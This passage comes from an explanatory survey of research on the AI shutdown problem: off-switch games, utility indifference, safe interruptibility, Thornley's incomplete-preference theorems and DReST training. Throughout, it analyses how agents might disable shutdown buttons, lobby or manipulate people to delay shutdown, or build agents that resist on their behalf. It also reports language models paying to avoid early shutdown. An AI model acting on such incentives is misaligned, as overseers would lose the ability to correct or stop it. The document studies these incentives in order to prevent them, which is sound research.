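This is the best the human and the assistant can do, so an assistant that fully shares the human's goal bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. The dominance argument fails because the human no longer always makes the right choice. On version 1.0, for example, an assistant that always waited would never run the legacy code, which is worth 3.

Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best policies if the human knows everything the assistant knows, even if neither knows everything. But giving the human only some of the missing information can make the assistant wait less. In another version of the example, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3,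 but the human has less control. Making the assistant less informed can also make it wait less.

The problem is solved if the assistant can tell the human everything it sees. In the file example, the human would then run the code only when it was worth 3 or 5, for an expected payoff of 2. Limited communication may not help, and in some games one extra message makes the assistant switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

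Garber and colleagues argue that, even when bypassing the human would give the human the highest payoff, designers might reasonably accept a lower one to keep control, because a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. One way to keep control is to rank deference above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that this ranking makes waiting optimal, whatever either side knows and however often the human errs.

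Even a robot with no private information may have other ways to find out what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. In the example where the action is worth either 10 or −6, waiting for a human with a 10% error rate is worth 4.2. If the robot could predict the human's true preferences with a 5% error rate, disabling the switch and relying on its own prediction would be worth 4.6.

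### The shared goal

The off-switch game's result depends mainly on the assumption that the robot's payoff is the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this point when comparing the game with a method meant to work for any goal, and describes giving an AI the aim of maximising the human's utility as a difficult open problem.

Suppose instead that the robot values the action at 10 whatever the human thinks of it. The human is still rational, knows U and vetoes the action half the time. Waiting is now worth 5 to the robot and acting is worth 10, so it bypasses the human. Making the robot uncertain about its own payoff doesn't change this unless the robot can learn about that payoff from the human's decision. If the action were equally likely to be worth 5 or 15 to the robot, depending on the weather, and the human's decision had nothing to do with the weather, the expected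 values would still be 5 for waiting and 10 for acting.

Changing the decision rule weakens the result much less. With a perfect human, a robot that shares the human's goal will still wait, whether it is cautious or risk-seeking. A robot with the wrong goal may bypass even a perfect human, and the better it is at maximising, the more reliably it will do so. Carey's faulty robot fails because a single flipped sign makes its goal differ from the human's.

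## Making an agent indifferent to being switched off

Utility indifference is meant to make shutdown safe, even when the agent has the wrong goal, by compensating the agent for being switched off.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of an AI wired to explosives. A person holds the detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person before turning. But if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, taking control would only add a step that could go wrong, so it would probably leave them alone. Designers need access to the AI's utility function to make it indifferent in this way, but they don't need to understand the function.

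Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what designers would want from such an agent. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least the following:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least reports that they are broken.
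- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

They then study a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and look for a utility function that meets five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
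4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalising the agent for deception, though seemingly simpler, would only make it search for ways of influencing people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

### The correction term

In one model of the shutdown problem, the agent acts, sees whether someone has pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The designers supply a normal utility function N and a shutdown utility function S, which rewards shutting down. The simplest combination uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

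Suppose the agent expects 10 if left on and 4 if shut down. If the chance of a press is q, its expected utility is

(1 − q) × 10 + q × 4 = 10 − 6q.

Lowering q, the chance of shutdown, from 50% to zero is worth 3 units of utility to the agent, so it would give up as much as 3 units to disable the button. If shutting down were worth 15 instead, the agent would prefer that someone press the button, and might do something harmful to get it pressed.

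The correction term f removes the difference. For each first action a,

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

Here f is 10 − 4 = 6, so shutting down now pays 4 + 6 = 10. In general,

EU(a) = (1 − q) × E[N | no press, a] + q × (E[S | press, a] + f(a)) = E[N | no press, a].

The chance of a press, q, drops out of the calculation. The agent compares first actions only by how well they would turn out if nobody pressed the button, so it won't give up anything to change q. The correction also doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent does whatever S rewards, which is to shut down.

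Armstrong's original version compares possible worlds that share the same history up to the event that determines whether the AI is switched off. He recommended making this event something the AI couldn't predict, like a quantum measurement. If the AI were certain that the button would be pressed, the average utility over worlds without a press would be zero divided by zero.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a similar correction for an agent that switches from one reward function to another. In its example, a robot at a concert first gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, then serves drinks to guests with wristbands. It loses a point if a human check finds a mistake, but humans check only 1% of guests. Its expected reward is about 0.50 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99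 if it gives everyone a wristband and so sells more drinks. The correction compensates the robot for any reward it could still have earned under the first function and subtracts its expected reward under the second. The robot then gains nothing from giving out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to guests who look old enough, and it still serves drinks to anyone with a wristband.

### Failures with a perfect maximiser

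Soares and colleagues found that the correction fails in two ways even when the agent maximises expected utility exactly.

The agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Including a stop command would lower its normal utility from 10 to 9.99. Leaving the command out would lower the value of shutdown from 4 to −1,000, because the machines would keep running. But the correction would then rise to 1,010, so the agent would expect 10 whether or not anyone pressed the button. It therefore leaves out the command to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the harm. Arbital's *Utility indifference* defines the problem as including a desire to preserve the switch, so the correction does not solve the problem as defined there.

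The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E[N | no press] would be 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though pressing the button doesn't change how the coin lands. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that its programmers would press the button.

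Soares and colleagues thought the news problem might be fixed by asking what would have happened if the button had not been pressed, instead of averaging over the cases where it isn't pressed. They considered the first failure harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it. They suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, although they didn't know what could replace it.

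Other versions have related weaknesses. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would lose nothing by deleting their correction, and suggest making it slightly inexact to give the agent some reason to keep it. Carey examined a simple version that gives the agent the utility it expected when it reached the point where the button works. The agent may still avoid that point if another route looks better.

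### Holtman's construction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) fixes much of this by changing when the agent calculates the correction. In one example, an agent runs a car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to delay the press. Without a correction, it lobbies whenever it has any power to delay the press.

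Holtman's agent calculates the correction at the moment of the press:

f = value of pursuing the normal goal from now on − value of pursuing the shutdown goal from now on.

With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power in the simulation. The correction also removes the reason to build the arm. When the arm presses the button, the coin has already landed tails and the normal goal is worth 0, so the agent gets 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching. Holtman simulated a similar gamble, in which the agent could win double its usual output or lose it all. The agent gambled even at a 30% chance of winning with the 2015 correction, but only at 50% or more with Holtman's. With Holtman's correction, it still ignored that losing would press the button.

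To give the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour, Holtman treats its reward function as part of the world, where it can be damaged. The agent then has an incentive to protect the whole function, including the part that applies after someone presses the shutdown button. Holtman also adds a penalty of 10,000 if an agent with the shutdown goal could no longer achieve that goal to a minimum degree. In one simulation, a fault was going to disable the electric assembly line, and the agent prevented this by building one car fewer only when the penalty was included.

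Holtman proves that the agent acts on its normal goal, including the penalty, until the button is pressed, and on its shutdown goal afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent preserves its reward function, and that the rest of the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent has. Without the second assumption, the agent could build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects the shutdown goal. This would lower the value the correction subtracts, and so raise the agent's bonus. An improved correction in the paper's appendix prevents this.

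The case for the other criteria is less strict, because it relies on engineers making the button hard to disable and on advanced agents preferring to build agents they can stop. Holtman also reports that an agent can meet all the criteria and still do some lobbying. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) says a related safety layer suppresses the incentive "partially, and sometimes fully". Another drawback, for the owners, is that the agent invests as if nobody will ever press the button. It may build a better production line for petrol cars just before it has to stop making them.

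### Agents that weigh risk differently

The proof of indifference relies on averaging by probability, because the correction replaces an uncertain future with its expected value. Suppose that staying on pays 20 or 0 with even odds, and shutting down pays a corrected 10 for certain:

| Rule | Staying on | Shutting down | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 10 | Either |
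| Cautious, r(p) = p² | 5 | 10 | Shutdown |
| Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p | 14.1 | 10 | To stay on |

The cautious agent has a reason to get someone to press its button, and the risk-seeking agent has a reason to resist. The correction as stated therefore works only if the agent averages utilities by probability.

We could try lowering the shutdown payoff to 5 for the cautious agent. It would then value a certain press and a certain absence of one equally. But if there is an even chance of a press, it faces a 25% chance of 0, a 50% chance of 5 and a 25% chance of 20, which is worth

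0.75² × 5 + 0.25² × 15 = 3.75.

This is less than 5, so the agent would pay to settle the matter either way, by disabling the button or by making sure someone presses it. No other fixed payoff works. For a payoff x between 0 and 20 and a chance q of a press, the agent's value is

5 + (x − 10)q + 5q²,

and no choice of x removes the last term. Payoffs outside this range fail too. The risk-seeking agent has the opposite problem. If we set its shutdown payoff to 14.1, an even chance of a press is worth about 15.2, so it would rather keep people undecided.

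Expected utility avoids this because its independence axiom implies that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them. The proof needs only this part of the axiom. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists a similarly weakened version of independence among the assumptions of Thornley's theorems on shutdown. If an agent satisfies the weaker condition, we can set its shutdown payoff to a guaranteed amount it considers as good as staying on, and the chance that the button is pressed no longer matters.

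Even for the cautious agent, one of two ways to save the result is to match the whole lottery, not just its average. If shutting down gives a payoff of 20 or 0 on the toss of another fair coin, the agent has an even chance of 20 or 0 whatever q is. Any agent whose choices depend only on the lottery over payoffs will then be indifferent. However, the designers would need to know every possible payoff and its probability, which is harder than knowing the average.

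The other way is for the agent to value its future in stages. It would first reduce the gamble on 20 or 0 to its value of 5, then consider whether someone will press the button. With a shutdown payoff of 5, its future is worth 5 whether or not the button is pressed, so no mixture of the two cases is worth less. Holtman asserts, without proof, that a more complex agent that dislikes unpredictability could also be corrigible. This is plausible for an agent that values its future in stages, but it isn't true of every cautious agent, as the example with the value of 3.75 shows.

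Completeness is easier to replace, at least for indifference to q, the chance of a press. If the agent has a set of utility functions, we can correct each one separately so that its value does not depend on q.

### Errors in the correction

Suppose the correction in the first example is 5 instead of 6. Shutting down then pays 9, and the agent's expected utility is 10 − q. If it can lower the chance of a press by 50 percentage points, doing so is worth 0.5. In general, an agent has a reason to interfere when

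size of the error × change in the chance of a press > cost of interfering.

Soares and colleagues note that a roughly correct payoff may be enough while manipulating people takes the agent a lot of effort, but that the payoff has to be more exact as manipulation takes less effort. An agent that gets better at persuading people would therefore need a more accurate payoff.

Holtman's factory example shows how sensitive the balance can be. Without the correction, the agent doesn't lobby if it gets a utility of exactly 2 for each electric car made after the button press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The agent also lobbied when Holtman applied only 90% of the correction.

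The agent doesn't have to be right about the world, however. If it wrongly expects 30 from staying on, a correction of 26 keeps it indifferent, because it then expects 30 from shutting down too. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise calculating the correction with the agent's own estimates. The correction also has to be updated as circumstances change. If we fix it at 6 and the agent then wins the lottery, the agent will have a new reason to avoid shutdown.

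In a trained system, one part might choose actions while another estimates the correction, and their errors might not match. A system that searches through many plans will tend to find one for which the correction is too generous, and that plan may well involve getting someone to press the button. Nayebi offers a different guarantee for an agent that ranks safety above its task, limiting the probability of a safety violation even when the learned values are slightly wrong and the planning is slightly suboptimal.

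### Ties and imperfect choice

An indifferent agent has no reason to disable the button, but also no reason not to. Holtman's agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone when it could do any of these without losing production. It left the button alone if interfering would lose it 1% of one step's production, and interfered if doing so would gain it 1%. If an agent could disable its button every day without losing anything, and tossed a coin each time to decide, the button would have less than a one in a thousand chance of still working after ten days.

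Even if interfering lowers the agent's utility, this stops the agent only if it reliably chooses the best option. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the button is pressed, and disabling it lowers utility by 1. Disabling the button is worth 9, while leaving it alone is worth 7 without the correction and 10 with it.

| Rule | Chance of disabling the button, no correction | Chance with the correction |
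|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% |
| Satisficer, threshold 8 | 100% | 50% |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 88% | 27% |

The correction helps the satisficer and the Boltzmann chooser, but it doesn't make either safe. The conclusion that the agent won't give up utility to interfere therefore depends on assuming that it chooses the best option.

*Corrigibility Transformation* gives the agent a slight preference for accepting shutdown requests over refusing them. It first lets the agent refuse any request without losing reward, so that the agent has no reason to give up reward to prevent shutdown in some other way. It then sets the reward for each action to what the agent would have expected to receive if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting requests. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. In a grid world where the agent could take a detour to disable shutdown requests, its best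 choice was to go straight to its target and accept any request it received.

The paper defines success in terms of optimal actions, and a tiny bonus is enough to make an agent that always takes the best action accept a request. An agent that chooses actions by a Boltzmann distribution with temperature 1 would accept 50.2% of the time if the bonus were 0.01, and 99.3% of the time if it were 5. The bonus is the same whatever else the agent does, so making it larger doesn't distort the agent's other choices. However, the method doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing requests when doing so doesn't lower its utility.

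### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines whether an agent will learn to avoid interruptions during training. In its example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, working outside seems to give an average reward of only 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors.

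Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change in what the agent does, and not as an event in its environment. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

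Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, b) over all actions b

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

Here r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If the human shuts the robot down outside, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa uses the shutdown instead, so it learns that going outside is worth less. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't.

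"Safely Interruptible Agents" shows that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, using an example with two actions. One earns 1 per step but exposes the agent to interruptions, and the other earns 0.9 per step and doesn't. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, these are worth 2 and 1.8 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to prefer the second. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen rather than the one the operator forced on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this is equivalent to adding a correction term to Sarsa, and that the same term is zero for Q-learning.

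This result assumes less maximising than utility indifference does. While it learns, the agent acts partly at random, and it has to keep trying every action in every state. Q-learning's estimates converge to the same values even if the agent never stops acting this way. Only the further conclusion that its behaviour becomes optimal requires the agent to settle on its best options. The estimates are still average rewards, so the proofs don't cover a learner that weighs risk differently. Such a learner could also ignore the actions that an operator forces on it, though.

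The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa also require a finite environment, an agent that can get from any state to any other, and an operator who leaves it enough freedom to explore. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't limit how biased the agent might be after a thousand interruptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the description of the world's state must exclude the agent and the shutdown signals. If being switched off were just another state, with no reward, Q-learning would learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. The update rule in Turner's objection to treating reward as a goal also adjusts behaviour directly.

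## Shutdown results for agents with incomplete or ranked preferences

Utility indifference makes the agent value shutting down and staying on exactly equally, so even a small error in the correction gives it a reason to interfere again. In his theorems on the shutdown problem, Elliott Thornley traces much of this fragility to the assumption that the agent has complete preferences.

### Thornley's three theorems

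In 2024, Thornley proved three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. In the First Theorem, the agent can lower, raise or leave unchanged the chance that the button is pressed, and its choice affects nothing else. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one.

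Thorstad sets out the theorem's six premises:

- *Menu independence*: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Transitivity*, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- *Better chances*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- *Indifference to shifts*: moving probability between two equally good lotteries makes no difference to the agent.
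- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts its own later choices and judges its present options accordingly.
- *Indifference to button manipulation*: the agent doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens.

This list does not include completeness or continuity, and it includes only two weaker consequences of independence, better chances and indifference to shifts. Thornley also assumes throughout that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, so the theorem does not cover satisficers.

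Better chances is a weak condition, but some agents violate it. One is the cautious agent with r(p) = p², which values an even chance of 20 or 0 at 5. Suppose it gets that gamble if it stays on and 5.1 for certain if it is shut down, so it prefers to be shut down. If the chance of a press is 30%, its overall prospect is worth 3.98. Lowering the chance to 10% raises this to 4.56, and raising the chance to 50% lowers it to 3.80. The agent therefore acts to make a press less likely even though it prefers being shut down to staying on, because it likes a mixture of the two less than either one for certain. So the First Theorem relies on some of what independence provides, though not all of it.

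The Second Theorem assumes an agent whose preferences satisfy menu independence, transitivity and completeness. If this agent has no preference between two lotteries, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other. Suppose its job is to discover facts, and it could discover zero to five of them in either a short run or a long run. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, so each short run can tie with at most one long run. The agent therefore has a preference about shutdown in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run.

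By the Third Theorem, agents patient enough to be useful will give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later press of the shutdown button, and more patient agents will give up more. To see why completeness matters here, we can write a run as a list of the agent's utility at each step. A patient agent might prefer ⟨4, 9⟩ to ⟨6, 6⟩. If it also prefers ⟨4, 9⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, it will give up 1 at the start to avoid shutdown. If it doesn't, completeness means it finds ⟨5, shutdown⟩ at least as good as ⟨4, 9⟩, and so better than ⟨6, 6⟩. It will then give up 1 at the start to be shut down. An agent with incomplete preferences could lack a preference between ⟨5, shutdown⟩ and either of the other two runs.

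The First and Second Theorems don't require a full expected utility maximiser. An agent that puts avoiding lies above any number of paperclips violates continuity, so no single utility function represents it, but it can meet every premise of both theorems. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) describes completeness as a condition common to the shutdown theorems. The First Theorem doesn't need it, because that theorem assumes a preference about shutdown and derives only interference with the button. But completeness makes such preferences nearly unavoidable in a useful agent.

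The theorems don't apply to Armstrong's correction because it violates menu independence. It sets the value of shutdown equal to that of the best available plan for staying on, so a plan that was as good as shutdown becomes worse than shutdown when a better plan is added.

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request could convince an AI that carrying on is dangerous, and an AI that cares about human wishes would care whether it had defied the request. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an aversion to manipulating the shutdown button that is strong and general enough to rely on. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it is about what agents will learn to value.

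### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have a kind of incomplete preferences called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it is shut down. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that last the same number of steps, but never between trajectories of different lengths.

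Suppose training goes wrong and a POST-agent cares only about paperclips. People want to shut it down after one step. Resisting would cost it one paperclip but would probably get it a second step:

| | Chance of one step | Paperclips | Chance of two steps | Paperclips in total | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

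An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. The POST-agent is meant to compare the options separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it runs for one step, and 3 instead of 2 if it runs for two, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property Neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between lengths.

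In practice, a POST-agent never faces a straight choice between a short run and a long one. Resistance to shutdown might fail, and people might change their minds, so both lengths stay possible whatever the agent does. Thornley argues that a competent agent will always treat both as possible, because an agent that gave some length zero probability could never change its mind by Bayes' rule, whatever evidence it saw. If a POST-agent did face a straight choice, we might expect it to resist half the time, since by Thornley's definition an agent without a preference chooses at random.

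The step from POST to Neutrality also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. Thornley's example is a free ice cream whose flavour depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

The result depends heavily on this assumption, and incompleteness alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the agent's incomplete preferences come from two utility functions. One counts paperclips, and the other counts paperclips but deducts 10 for a second step. Resisting scores higher on the first function (1.8 against 1.2), but allowing shutdown scores higher on the second (0.2 against −7.2), so the agent has no preference and resists half the time. Dropping completeness in this standard way preserves independence but doesn't produce neutrality. Thornley's agents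 give up independence as well.

### Can a neutral agent be useful?

Neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can either take $1 now or invest to earn $3 on the next step, with a 1% chance of being shut down before then. Taking the dollar is better if the agent is shut down and investing is better if it isn't, so Neutrality permits either choice.

To settle such cases, Thornley adds conditions from which a stronger rule, Neutrality+, follows. The agent maximises

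score(X) = Σ u_l(X given length l),

where the sum runs over every length that has some chance of occurring, and u_l measures how much the agent values runs of length l. With equal scales, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The formula leaves out the probability of each length. The agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down, although its actual beliefs can be accurate.

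Designers can choose the scales in training. If they made a dollar count five times as much in a one-step run, taking the dollar would score 6 and investing would score 3, so the agent would take the dollar, as it would if early shutdown were likely. Armstrong's and Holtman's agents can't be adjusted this way because they plan as if shutdown will never come.

A neutral+ agent therefore has complete preferences over the choices it meets in deployment. It maximises something other than expected utility. In training, it learns to choose randomly between definite lengths, which is meant to make it ignore the odds of each length in deployment.

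Ignoring those odds can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. It will earn a further $100 if it stays on, which has a 99% chance of happening if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent stays on, so a neutral agent steals, even though the user can expect $100 from work and only $3 from theft. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted shutdown.

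Thorstad considers the loss of performance a serious drawback. If a POST-agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one and chooses each half the time, it averages 50.5 coins. Adding coins to the long run can make the shortfall as large as we like. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they measure success within each run length because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would violate POST.

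### Training agents to choose randomly

The training method, called DReST, pays an agent less for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent plays many rounds in environments that look identical to it, and can't remember what it chose before. In round i its reward is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The agent's score is c, and m is the best possible score for that length. Dividing by m removes the usual advantage of longer runs. Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent chose the short run in the first two rounds, the best short run now earns a reward of 0.9 and the best long run earns 1.11. The agent would earn more by alternating, but it can't remember its choices, so it does best by choosing randomly. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that any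 policy earning the most expected reward chooses evenly between lengths and does as well as possible within each.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that learned to navigate a single grid. The agents learned to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and to collect coins effectively within each length.

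Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 small grids, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown, and tested them on 200 grids based on new designs. They measured neutrality by entropy,

−Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l),

which is 1 if the agent splits its choices evenly between two lengths, about 0.47 if it splits them 90 to 10, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. DReST agents scored about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64%. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped to prevent the agents from memorising the training grids.

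An October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports experiments on four language models, replacing earlier results that partly reflected the order in which the options appeared. In training, each of 2,048 prompts described a task and let the model choose when to be shut down, and usually whether to deliver good or poor work. On 500 new prompts, models trained with an ordinary reward had average neutrality scores between 0.02 and 0.06. The DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 and still nearly always chose the better work.

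The harder test was whether this would make the models unwilling to pay to affect shutdown. In one prompt, a model had a 65% chance of stopping early with a score of 3 and a 35% chance of stopping later with a score of 9. It could spend time on a script that changed these chances to 25% and 75% but lowered both scores by 2. The script would raise its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline. The models hadn't seen choices between uncertain shutdown times in training. The table gives how often they paid:

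| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gains, ordinary reward | Small gains, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model in the predicted direction, but the models still paid to avoid an early shutdown in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. A fully neutral model would never pay. This result doesn't refute Thornley's derivation, because the models satisfied POST only approximately. It does show that a model can have a fairly high neutrality score and still pay most of the time.

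The training seems to have taught the models something about shutdown in particular, at least in written choices like these, rather than just making their answers more random. More random answers would explain a fall from 87% towards 50%, but not the two results below 50% on the test with small gains. The DReST models also still took 95% to 100% of opportunities to affect shutdown when doing so improved their score for at least one length and lowered it for neither. These results don't yet show how a model would behave while working on a long task with real access to its own controls.

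### Uncertainty, other agents and further training

Neutrality can fail when an agent treats surviving as evidence about its own abilities. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks that resisting and getting a second step would show it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips in a one-step run and 10 in a two-step run, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. With equal scales, resisting scores 10 and allowing shutdown scores 4, so a neutral+ agent resists.

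Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If a feeble attempt would raise the chance of a second step only from 10% to 10.01%, but the agent would expect 11 paperclips if it survived, the agent makes the attempt and almost certainly fails. This is less reassuring if a single easy command would disable the switch. And when resisting requires no sacrifice, Neutrality doesn't rule it out, so a POST-agent has the same problem with ties as Holtman's indifferent agent.

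Uncertainty also brings back the problem of managing the news. Suppose an agent has earned $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands badly, the agent will run for one more step and earn nothing more. If it lands well, there is an 80% chance of shutdown before that step, but the agent will earn another $3 if it gets there. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that would resist shutdown on its behalf and lower that chance to 20%. This would raise the average total among the longer runs from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of them would follow a good toss. With equal scales, a neutral+ agent would pay up to about 42 cents to build the robot.

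Once the coin has landed well, however, the agent won't give up anything to resist. Its ranking of the two options has changed even though the bad toss would have been the same under both, which violates independence. Thornley expects the drawbacks of commitments like the robot to outweigh the benefits, and expects agents to choose ways of making them that take few resources and are easy to see. The argument depends on people noticing in time to step in.

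A neutral agent can still protect itself from accidents. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car makes a robot's run worse but not shorter. The robot will therefore wait for a gap in the traffic. By the same reasoning, it might also resist operators who cut its power without sending the signal.

The agent might also build other agents. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of its authors accepted that POST alone doesn't guarantee anything about them. Exact copies would be neutral too, and building a capable agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a separate training process, which the original agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide. This makes dangerous successors easier to catch but doesn't rule them out, so POST doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' criterion about building other agents.

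Further training is another risk, since ordinary rewards often favour longer runs. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B had a neutrality score of 0.23 and paid to affect shutdown in 81% of its answers on the main test. Fine-tuning with an ordinary reward lowered the score to 0.03 and raised the rate to 87%. Developers who retrained a POST-agent to make it less reckless would need to keep rewarding random choice between lengths, or they might remove the property that made retraining possible. Cullen and colleagues hope that POST will be easier to instil than good values, because anyone can observe how long a run lasts, but they haven't yet compared the two. Another worry is that others could exploit an agent's incomplete preferences, which might push the agent to complete them.

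### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi keeps a maximising agent with complete preferences and changes what it values. The agent's utility has five parts, in order of priority:

1. Deference: it gets +1 for waiting for the human, and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it loses utility if its actions change the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gets +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
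4. Caution: it loses utility if its actions change what it could achieve on a range of other goals.
5. The task: it gets whatever its action is worth to the human, between −B and B.

The total is a weighted sum, U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, in which each weight is larger than the next. The gaps between them must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅,

α₃ > α₄/2 + B·α₅,

α₄ > 2B·α₅/|c|,

where c is a negative number between −1 and 0 that sets how large a loss of caution the task must not outweigh.

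Theorem 1 applies to a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, with messages from the assistant added. If the weights meet the theorem's conditions, every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Among the policies that do all this, the optimal ones are those that do best at the task.

Suppose B = 10, c = −0.5 and the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, which meet all three conditions. If the agent acts without asking, it loses 2 on deference. It could gain at most 1.2 on truthfulness, 0.5 on caution and 0.2 on the task, or 1.9 in total. It can't gain anything on switch access, because waiting already leaves the switch alone.

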